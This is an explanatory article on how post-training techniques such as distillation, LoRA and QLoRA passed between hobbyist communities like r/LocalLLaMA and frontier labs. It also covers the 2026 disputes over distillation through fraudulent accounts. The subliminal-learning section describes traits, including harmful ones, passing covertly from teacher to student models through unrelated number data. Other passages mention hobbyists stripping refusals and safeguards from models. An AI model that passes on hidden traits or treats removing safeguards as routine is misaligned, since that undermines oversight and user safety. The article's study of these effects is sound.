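# How alignment techniques travel between hobbyist model communities and frontier labs

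## Hobbyists, labs and what counts as a documented transfer

Alignment techniques are methods for making a language model behave as somebody wants, such as by following instructions, keeping to a style, refusing certain requests, or no longer refusing them. Many come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which let anyone download their models. Other techniques come from hobbyists, people who run and modify models outside any job and usually post the results online. University groups, small companies, platforms and nonprofits act as intermediaries between the two, often turning somebody else's idea into a working tool.

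Techniques pass among these groups in every direction. For example, a lab publishes a paper, a student implements it, and forum members improve the code. A year later, the lab may use the improved version, or it may have developed the same thing independently. The main difficulty in documenting a transfer is telling which of these happened.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers set the weights in stages. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects, divides a model's life into pre-training, post-training and reuse after release.

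Pre-training uses the most computing power. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it assigns more probability to the word that came next. The resulting base model has learned grammar and many facts but has not been trained to be helpful. Given the question "How do I get red wine out of a shirt?", it may well continue with three more questions about laundry, because web pages often contain lists of questions.

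Post-training turns this into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction examples: people, or other models, write requests together with good answers, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce the answers. This is supervised fine-tuning. After it often comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in two steps. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model that gives any answer a score, r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

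P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. In the second step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find strange text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is then the average of

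r(answer) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β is a number that the developer picks. In its standard form the procedure keeps several large models in memory at once, which put it out of reach of most people at home.

Outsiders can do post-training because it costs far less than pre-training. It also matters more than it used to, because improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from work done after the initial training, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

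Whoever deploys the model can then add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, such as "answer briefly" or "never discuss competitors". The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting it removes its effect. Finally, if the developer releases the weights, other people can modify the model themselves.

### What an open-weight release allows

A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where outsiders can only send text and get text back, while a company that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the open model, train it further on their own data, quantize it (store each weight with fewer bits to save memory) or use it to train a smaller one. They can also average its weights with those of a related model, and read or alter its activations, the intermediate numbers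 it computes while processing text. They can do all this without the developer's system prompts or output filters, and the developer can't take the weights back once people have copied them.

The weights usually come without the training data or the full training recipe. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running dispute among users over whether such a release should be called "open source". Purists want everything needed to rebuild the model. Pragmatists answer that hardly anyone could afford to rebuild it, and that the weights are the useful part. The pragmatists' view fits hobbyist practice, because hobbyists nearly always start from someone else's finished weights.

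### Where hobbyists meet, and what they want

Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after LLaMA, the model family Meta first released in early 2023. Its members wrote 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments between March 2023 and January 2025. They talk on the forum but keep their code mostly on GitHub and their model files on Hugging Face, a company since acquired by the chipmaker Nvidia. Hugging Face's site hosts nearly two million models, along with datasets and discussion pages. Smaller groups organise on Discord, a chat service, where much of the early discussion of an idea takes place and search engines can't find it.

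Developers of the original models follow some of this. Linåker and colleagues list GitHub issues, Hugging Face discussions, Discord, Slack, Reddit and mailing lists as channels through which developers receive feedback. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that pretty much only two language model evaluations were worth trusting, one of them the comments section of r/LocalLLaMA.

Privacy is one reason to run a model at home. A forum member objected to sending data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data", and another used models in therapy work and could not let patients' words leave the building. Behaviour seems to match the talk. Zufferey and colleagues, whose survey data *PrivacySIM* (2026) reuses, found that people who run their own models share most kinds of personal information with them more often than other users share with theirs. (People who like to confide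 in chatbots may also be the ones who bother to set up a local one.)

Members also discuss cost, which favors running models at home in some cases but not others. One member worked out that processing eight billion tokens, the word fragments that models read, took $20 of electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself at OpenAI's prices. Others want stability after a provider's unannounced update broke their software, or want to experiment without keeping track of usage charges.

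Members also dislike refusals. They complain of "paternalistic" filters, and one compared a model limited for safety to a knife too dull to cut. They use "uncensored" versions for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. Many see the ability to remove safeguards as a reason to download open-weight models, although safety researchers consider it a main risk of releasing them.

Lee and colleagues can show that these motives exist but not how common each is. They drew their 134 posts from the most-commented threads on chosen topics, and a single researcher coded them. Members who use a model for routine work such as sorting invoices, and don't post about it, would hardly appear in the sample.

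The same study includes an example of how the work accumulates without anyone planning it. A member posted WizardVicunaLM, a model fine-tuned with a new training method, but could not train larger versions. Commenters asked for them, and several then donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in quantized form for people with weaker machines.

### People who fit more than one description

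Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, the program that let ordinary computers run LLaMA. Meta's release needed Nvidia hardware, but Gerganov aimed to run the model on a MacBook. His program "was hacked in an evening", according to its first description, which Willison recalled in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026). Within three years, the project had grown into a company, ggml.ai, which had joined Hugging Face.

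Xuan-Son Nguyen's path is even harder to label. In *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026), Nguyen describes finding llama.cpp in early 2023 as a final-year cybersecurity student with a laptop and no hardware for large models, building a web interface for it, and contributing code from late 2023. Hugging Face's chief technology officer got in touch in mid-2024, and Nguyen started there that August. Nguyen's Hugging Face page still has the motto "Doing AI for fun, not for profit", but the job includes preparing llama.cpp for unreleased models under non-disclosure agreements with their makers. Nguyen's GitHub profile, *Hacking things on llama.cpp*, lists work on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models "in partnership" with OpenAI and on image support for Google's Gemma 3 with Google.

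Whole groups also move from hobbyist communities to labs. Karan, a member of Nous Research, which makes the Hermes family of models, told the Changelog podcast that Nous began as a distributed collective of researchers. Karan started out by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write like Poe and Lovecraft. Jeffrey Quesnelle, speaking on a TWiT podcast, called Nous a "research collective turned company". On Hugging Face, the developer known as Teknium belongs to Nous, to volunteer groups such as OpenOrca, and to the organisation page of Alibaba's Qwen team. Such membership shows only that somebody added the account, not that Teknium has a job there, but it does mean that hobbyists and a lab may share a private workspace.

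For this reason, it makes more sense to label people by their role when they did the work. Nguyen, for example, was a hobbyist as a student and now works for an intermediary, Hugging Face.

### Users who invent

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, proposed a theory of such people in *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), which sorts innovators by how they expect to gain. Users expect to benefit from using a product, and manufacturers from selling it. One firm can be both, like Boeing, which manufactures aircraft and uses machine tools. Users who invent tend to be "lead users", who have a need before most others do and stand to gain a lot from a solution. They know details of that need that are hard to convey to anyone else, while manufacturers know their own production methods. Users therefore tend to develop new functions, while manufacturers tend to improve functions that people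 already know they want.

Users also often give their inventions away, because secrets rarely last, other people send back improvements, and sharing can earn them a reputation. Manufacturers can then use the design for free. Von Hippel's opening example is windsurfing in Hawaii, where Larry Stanley added footstraps to a board so that riders would not lose it in mid-jump. Within a day or two, several boards in his group of about ten friends had straps. By 1998 more than a million people windsurfed, and a large fraction of the boards on sale included features that users had developed.

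Von Hippel (2002), in *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks*, argues that users can do without a manufacturer entirely if some of them have enough reason to innovate, some have a reason to publish, and solutions spread cheaply. A fine-tuned model is a file, so it meets the last condition about as well as anything could.

If the theory holds for language models, hobbyists should be the first to develop functions that labs have little reason to offer, such as running on a laptop, very long role-play or freedom from refusals, and they should publish what they find. Labs should adopt the findings that help them sell something, which would favour efficiency over the removal of safeguards. Labs should also spend money helping hobbyists. *Free Innovation* (von Hippel, 2017) describes producers who supply tools to users and then use what the users develop, and Nguyen's pre-release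 work with Google and OpenAI looks like an example.

Most user inventions never spread beyond their inventor. In national surveys of six countries, von Hippel and co-workers found that only 5% to 21% had spread to anyone else. Some were useful only to the inventor, but even among Finnish inventors who believed their design would be valuable to many people, just 19% had tried to show it to a company. Spreading an invention takes effort from the inventor, while the benefit goes to strangers. Forums make sharing much easier, but somebody at a lab still has to notice the post.

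Open models also differ from windsurf boards and ordinary open software as a source of evidence, because outsiders rarely change the files in organisations' model repositories. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compared 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with 1.4 million model repositories on Hugging Face. Among the people who changed files in organisations' model repositories, 79.55% belonged to the organisation, 19.36% were Hugging Face staff and 1.09% were outsiders. An earlier study had found that outsiders made 56.7% of the changes in company-owned software projects. Outsiders make up about nine in ten participants in discussions of the models, but they mostly discuss how to use the models and how well they perform.

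The ten developers Ye and Zhou interviewed gave practical reasons. A programmer can judge a changed line of code by reading it, but not a changed weight, which is one number among billions. Volunteers can't each work on a separate layer of a network. Checking an improvement may also take a cluster of expensive processors.

This is more of a problem for a simple version of the theory, in which users improve the product itself, than for the claim that their methods spread. Ye and Zhou counted changes to model repositories, and if a lab read about a trick on a forum and used it in its next training run, that would not show up in those counts. Any influence of hobbyists on labs has to travel through papers, code, datasets and people, so those are the places to look for it.

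### Telling a transfer from a coincidence

For each technique, we need to find out who first stated the idea in public, who released working code or weights that strangers could use, and which labs adopted it, going by their technical reports and published files. We also need to find out what connects each adopter to the source.

The connection may be a documented transfer, in which a citation, shared code, a statement by those involved or people moving between the groups links one group's use of a method to the other's work. It may be a parallel origin, in which two groups developed the method separately or both took it from the same earlier paper. Or it may be a reaction, in which a lab changes its conduct because of what hobbyists did without adopting their method, for example by training a model to withstand a popular modification.

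These kinds of evidence differ in strength. Shared code is strong evidence, since two programmers seldom choose the same function names and odd constants by chance. A citation proves that researchers knew of the earlier work by the time they wrote their paper, but they may have had the idea before learning of it. Participants can describe what happened, but people tend to overestimate their own contribution. A change of employer shows only that someone could have brought knowledge from one group to the other. Nguyen's case documents close contact between llama.cpp and two frontier labs, as well as those labs' interest in having their models run in a program that began as one person's evening project. It is not evidence that either lab trained a model differently as a result.

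Similarity and dates are weaker evidence than any of these. Stanley recalled that Jürgen Honscheid came from West Germany in 1978 and "discovered jumping, which was new to him", although Stanley and Mike Horgan had been jumping since 1974 or 1975. The dates are clear and the technique is the same, but Honscheid could have seen the locals jump or discovered it on his own, and Stanley's account fits both. Von Hippel expects duplication wherever users don't share their designs, because people with similar needs will independently invent similar things. Duplication is even more likely with language models, because thousands of people read the same papers in the same week and run into the same memory limits, and there may be only two or three sensible ways around them.

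Dates also mislead because they record publication rather than first use. A lab may have used a method privately for a year before a hobbyist posted it, or a hobbyist may have explained it on a Discord server months before the first paper, in a message that nobody can now find. Developers of open-weight models often publish long technical reports and working code, so a borrowed method has a fair chance of appearing in them, while closed labs disclose much less about how they train. The number of documented transfers is therefore a minimum, and for closed labs it could be far below the true figure.

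## Training small models on the answers of lab models

Hobbyists can't download GPT-4 or Claude, but they can collect thousands of answers from such a model and train a small open-weight model to write similar ones. In this method, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. The idea came from a frontier lab, Google, where Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed the best-known version in 2014.

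In that version the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability q(v) and the student gives it p(v), training lowers

−Σ q(v) log p(v)

at each position in the text, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Outsiders usually see only the token that the teacher picked, so for them the quantity shrinks to −log p(picked token). That is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, call it "model imitation" to keep the two apart, but most people now use "distillation" for both.

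### Alpaca and Vicuna

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, but leaked copies soon circulated as torrents, as Manson recalls in notes on Alpaca. Hobbyists soon got the model running on small devices. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records a report of it running on a Pixel 6 phone on 13 March at 26 seconds per token. A day later, an older Pixel 5 took one second per token. But LLaMA was a base model, so it didn't reliably follow instructions.

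Also on 13 March, a Stanford group released a cheap fix, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They started from 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with a good answer, which people had written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct. They put some of these into a prompt as examples and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write more instructions of the same kind, along with the answers. This gave them 52,000 different examples for less than $500.

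The next step is to filter the data, because generated data contain repeats and web data have worse problems. Gudibande and colleagues began with about 90,000 shared ChatGPT conversations and had about 50,000 left after removing repeated queries and non-English text. The last step is supervised fine-tuning. The Stanford group spent less than $100 to train the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA for three hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

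The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. It appeared to match text-davinci-003 for under $600, although the group noticed that it seemed to make things up more often, such as when it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The group held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance, but it had already published the data and the recipe. Other developers rebuilt Alpaca, some using LoRA adapters.

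Vicuna, built by students and advisers from several universities, followed on 30 March. The team didn't need to generate training conversations because ChatGPT's users had already done so. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they took about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. They adapted Alpaca's training scripts to conversations with many turns, computed the loss only on the chatbot's replies, and raised the maximum length from 512 tokens to 2,048. Training the 13-billion-weight version cost about $300. This is the strongest kind of documented transfer, since the Vicuna team reused Alpaca's code and thanked the Alpaca team for their advice.

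To test Vicuna, the team asked GPT-4 to score its answers and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, which is the source of the claim that Vicuna has "90% ChatGPT quality". An asterisk in the title leads to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna looks weaker when questions are counted instead of points, because GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer 55% of the time.

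### From ShareGPT to OpenHermes

LMSYS had no plan to release its conversations, but an anonymous account posted a collection on Hugging Face as ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered. In *Life after DPO*, a lecture at Stanford, Lambert (2024) called ShareGPT data a key resource that developers had used extensively, and also a legal grey area, because most people who compiled such datasets had no licence or consent. The lecture also lists OpenChat, a model trained on filtered ShareGPT data in June 2023.

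In October 2023, Teknium of Nous Research released an OpenHermes model built on Mistral 7B. Lambert attributes its strength to careful filtering of synthetic data and a better base model than earlier projects had. Teknium describes the training data for the next version, OpenHermes 2.5, as about a million examples, mostly written by GPT-4, with some taken from other people's open datasets. Hobbyists no longer needed to pay a lab for answers, because others had already bought and posted them. Other projects used the lab model to grade answers. UltraFeedback collected GPT-4's scores for other models' answers, and Hugging Face used those scores to train its Zephyr model.

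Hobbyists could instead train on human-written data such as OpenAssistant, a dataset published in April 2023. More than 13,500 volunteers produced its 161,443 messages in 35 languages and added 461,292 quality ratings. A year later, Lambert still called it the only human-written dataset of that size to have been released. Most people chose to generate data with a script, which isn't surprising, since Alpaca's data had cost $500 and OpenAssistant's had required a worldwide campaign.

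### What the students learned

Several people on Gudibande's team had built Koala, a model much like Vicuna, and three had given the Vicuna team feedback. The team trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output from ShareGPT, a research dataset and Discord servers where people talked to ChatGPT bots. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

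The benchmarks gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT got 31% right, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Broad imitation made the models less accurate about facts and didn't improve their coding or general knowledge. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more conversations didn't. Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers in the style of the test closed more than half of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT.

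The crowd workers had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT used a list in its answer, the base LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The researchers had also left coding prompts out of the human test because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. This omission probably made the models look better than they were.

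Their explanation is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, while a little fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. If so, imitating a teacher model that knows more may even do harm, because a student trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge learns to guess.

This account was fair for the methods of 2023 but not for those that followed. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and a student model trained on that working can learn the teacher's method as well as its style. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, it solved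 47.0%.

The two results can be reconciled. The R1 data were concentrated on subjects such as mathematics and code, where a developer can check answers and discard wrong ones, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works when the data closely match the test. They had also named better base models as the way to make progress, and hobbyists had such models by 2025. The "false promise" was that a few thousand chats could turn a weak model into ChatGPT, and rejecting it doesn't imply that distillation can't pass on ability.

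### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, a student copied things that a person could see in the training text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and explain how it works:

1. The researchers tell the teacher, in its system prompt, that it loves cats.
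2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune the student on 10,000 of these sequences, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

In the original experiments, traits passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but Cloud and colleagues didn't see the effect when the base models differed. The numbers therefore don't seem to encode traits in a form that any model could learn. One hypothesis is that tokens become entangled inside a model, so that raising the probability of "cat" also raises the probability of certain numbers, and training on those numbers raises the probability of "cat". The effect would then depend on the base model, because different base models would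 have different entanglements.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile and depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how large a change the adapter can represent. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, this rose to 50.4% with an adapter of rank 32 but only 22.0% at rank 256. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights, and largely vanished when they removed the system prompt used in training. They found no effect with Llama 3.1.

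This is more reassuring for a lab than for hobbyists, who often train adapters because they can't afford anything else. Hobbyists may also keep a model's default system prompt, the setting where the trait survived.

For the hobbyist models of 2023, though, subliminal learning probably mattered little. Alpaca and Vicuna had OpenAI teachers and a Meta base model, so whatever they inherited was in the text, where anybody could read and edit it. As Gudibande and colleagues added ChatGPT conversations, their models became less toxic because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had paid for that behaviour and decided where it applied. Hobbyists who trained on ShareGPT got OpenAI's tone and many of its views on what to refuse without choosing them, but some filtered the refusals out.

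The risk is greater when the teacher and student belong to the same family, as when someone trains a Qwen model on the answers of another Qwen derivative. In that case, reading through the data may not be enough. Harmful traits can transfer too, as Cloud and colleagues found with a teacher they had made broadly harmful by fine-tuning it on insecure code. The Nief results suggest some practical checks, such as testing the student with the system prompt used in training and comparing adapters of several ranks.

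### Terms of use and the disputes of 2026

Labs objected to imitation before hobbyists took it up. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and the Stanford group gave this as one of three reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research. Such terms bind the person who opens an account, but it's much less clear that they bind somebody who downloads a dataset. ShareGPT let researchers collect ChatGPT's answers without using OpenAI's service.

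By 2026 the labs were accusing other companies of training on their models' answers. In February OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and using new methods to hide it, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a congressional committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

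Anthropic's description also shows how much the method had changed since Alpaca. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces worked solutions for a student model to copy. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had mentioned this use of a teacher model in 2023 but hadn't tested it.

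In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) that distillation is the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and added that American firms help supply the training data.

The evidence that this happened is stronger than the evidence for how much it mattered. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. The agencies, however, infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy, and a count of requests can't show how good a model would have been without distillation. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and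 mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, so at best they could have contributed to later versions.

Critics reply that American labs also trained on other people's work without asking. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, points out that the US Justice Department filed a brief on 1 September defending training on copyrighted text as fair use, eight days before the security agencies called distillation malicious. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical reaction online and recalls that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation can be theft if nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Some American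 investors would rather have American labs use distillation too. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested "an American distillation regime", quoted in Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026).

The reply is a strong objection to the word "theft" but a weaker one to the rest of Anthropic's complaint, because Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to fake accounts, violations of its terms, and access from countries where it doesn't sell Claude. But the authors' case against Anthropic was also partly about how the company got its training text, so the parallel still partly holds.

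Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. In the 2023 results, however, students did learn to refuse in general conversation. Both can be true, because a dataset of coding and tool-use tasks would contain few refusals for a student to learn from, and distillation cannot copy the filters and account checks that a lab runs outside its model.

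Hobbyists are not the target of these accusations, and they are allowed to train on some lab models. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for instance, explicitly allows people to train other models on its output. But the labs' defences may affect small projects too. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those routes most, and a student group repeating Alpaca with Claude might well apply through one of them. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A month later, however, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) still described the practice in China as broadening.

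The three agencies also advise labs to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. If somebody posted those answers as a dataset, the hobbyists who downloaded it would have no easy way of knowing that the answers had been altered.

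## Low-rank and quantized fine-tuning

Alpaca's data were cheap, but training the model took eight data-centre GPUs, and few hobbyists have even one. Their main constraint is memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights, takes more than 780 GB of memory. A top gaming card of the time had 24 GB. The 780 GB works out to 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which training should move it), and eight for two running averages that the usual training algorithm, Adam, keeps for every weight it changes.

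Hobbyists reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning by training far fewer parameters and storing the rest in fewer bits, which is called quantization. They invented neither technique, but they built file formats and programs for quantized models that frontier labs later used in their own releases.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, came from Microsoft, where Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, were trying to solve a large company's problem. Anyone who fine-tuned GPT-3 for 100 different tasks would have to store 100 copies of a 350 GB model. They suspected that fine-tuning changes a model in a fairly simple way, so that a few patterns could reproduce most of the change to a weight matrix. LoRA therefore leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction:

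W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Here r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, so the optimizer trains 131,072 numbers, less than 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

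Low-rank fine-tuning cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank-4 corrections to only some of the matrices, the trained part took up 35 MB, so a company could keep 100 customised versions in 354 GB instead of 35 TB. It could also add BA into W permanently before using the model, so that the correction didn't slow the model down.

A file of that size is easy to post online, and hobbyists began trading adapters much as they traded datasets. SuperHOT, an adapter for role-play, helped spread a technique for extending a model's context. LoRA removes nearly all the memory that training adds, but the model's 175 billion weights still take up 350 GB at two bytes each.

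### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization reduces the memory needed to store the model's weights. The 65 billion weights of the largest LLaMA take 130 GB at 16 bits each and 32.5 GB at 4 bits, but a 4-bit weight can have only sixteen possible values.

A simple scheme divides each weight by a scale and rounds the result to a whole number from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the scale is 0.10, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 2, which the program later reads back as 0.20. If the same group also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would be 1.0, and 0.23 would round to zero. To limit the rounding error from such outliers, programs cut the matrix into small blocks, often of 32 or 64 weights, and give each block its own scale. Storing a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or about 4 GB for the 65-billion-weight model.

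Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits after training works tolerably well for running the model but badly for training it further, because a single training step usually changes a weight by much less than the gap between adjacent values among the sixteen that 4 bits can represent.

### How QLoRA combines the two

Dettmers and co-workers at the University of Washington avoided this problem by never changing the rounded weights. They quantized the base model to 4 bits, froze it, and trained 16-bit LoRA adapters on top. Each time the computer needs a layer, it converts that layer's weights back to 16 bits, does the multiplication, and discards the converted copy. Gradients still pass backwards through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier layers.

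QLoRA uses three techniques to fit fine-tuning into limited GPU memory while preserving quality. The first is a number format called 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4). The weights of a trained network mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so evenly spaced values represent them poorly. NF4 spaces its sixteen values so that about equally many weights fall on each, and includes an exact zero. Averaged over models with up to 13 billion weights, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 27.4 with NF4 and 34.3 with ordinary 4-bit integers. The second technique, double quantization, also compresses the scaling factors stored with the weights. This cuts their storage from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB on the largest LLaMA. The third, paged optimizers, moves Adam's running averages into the computer's ordinary memory when a long text causes a spike in GPU memory use,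 and back when the optimizer needs them.

Together these techniques cut the memory requirement from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, the capacity of a single professional card. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. Averaged over four sizes of LLaMA and two datasets, models scored 53.0% with 16-bit bases, 53.1% with NF4 bases, and 52.2% with plain 4-bit floating-point bases. Full fine-tuning of the two largest models was too expensive for the researchers as well, so they did not compare it with QLoRA at those sizes.

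### Guanaco and its 99.3%

To show what the method could do, the team trained a family of chatbots called Guanaco on data from OpenAssistant, the collection that volunteers had written by hand. The team kept only the top-rated reply at each point in a conversation, which left about 9,000 examples. Training the largest model took 24 hours on one GPU, and training the 33-billion-weight version took less than 12 hours on a consumer card.

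GPT-4 then scored Guanaco and ChatGPT on the same 80 questions that the Vicuna team had used, and the largest Guanaco got 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. This widely cited figure is the mean of 96.7%, when ChatGPT's answer came first in the prompt, and 101.9%, when Guanaco's did. The results differed because GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever answer came first. The 95% margin of error was ±4.4 points.

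There were other reasons to doubt GPT-4 as a judge. It agreed only weakly with human raters on individual questions (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the raters didn't agree very well with each other either (0.42). The raters ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight chatbots, while GPT-4 ranked it last. On a larger set of 953 prompts, ChatGPT came out slightly ahead of the largest Guanaco.

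Training had not added knowledge, at least as measured by MMLU. The largest Guanaco scored 62.2%, slightly below the 63.4% of the LLaMA model it started from. Training on the FLAN v2 dataset instead produced the best MMLU score but one of the worst chat scores. These results fit the finding of Gudibande and colleagues that a little fine-tuning mostly changes style, and they suggest that human-written chats could do this about as well as ChatGPT's answers. Dettmers and his co-authors wrote that current chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy. The paper's lasting result was the reduction in memory use, which doesn't depend on how people judge a chatbot's answers.

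### From Microsoft to home computers

LoRA reached hobbyists through code as well as the paper. On 13 March 2023, the day Stanford announced Alpaca, a GitHub user called tloen opened a repository, *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), containing Alpaca's data file. A working version followed about 24 hours later. It trained a model in under five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. The README credits Hugging Face's PEFT library for LoRA and Tim Dettmers's bitsandbytes for quantization. Hugging Face also gave the project computing time for a public demonstration. By January 2024 the repository had 17,803 stars and 2,169 copies made by other users, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

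This is a documented transfer from Microsoft and the University of Washington, through Hugging Face, to a project that people could run at home. It happened two months before the QLoRA paper, so Dettmers already had home users when the paper came out. He and Luke Zettlemoyer had already argued for 4-bit precision in a 2022 paper, before LLaMA existed, which suggests that home users didn't set his agenda. The QLoRA team did use Alpaca's data and Vicuna's questions in its experiments. It also thanked outside testers of bitsandbytes, as well as Younes Belkada, who helped build QLoRA into Hugging Face's Transformers library. The library still offers NF4 as one of its quantized loading options.

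llama.cpp, Georgi Gerganov's program for running LLaMA on a MacBook, produced a separate family of formats. Its GGUF files each hold a model's weights and the settings needed to run them. Labels such as Q4_0 and Q4_K_M describe how the weights are rounded. Q4_0 is a plain 4-bit scheme with one scale per block, while Q4_K_M uses extra bits for some of the more sensitive parts. The small company Unsloth makes free software for fine-tuning with adapters on limited memory and posts quantized copies of new models.

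### Labs that train for low precision

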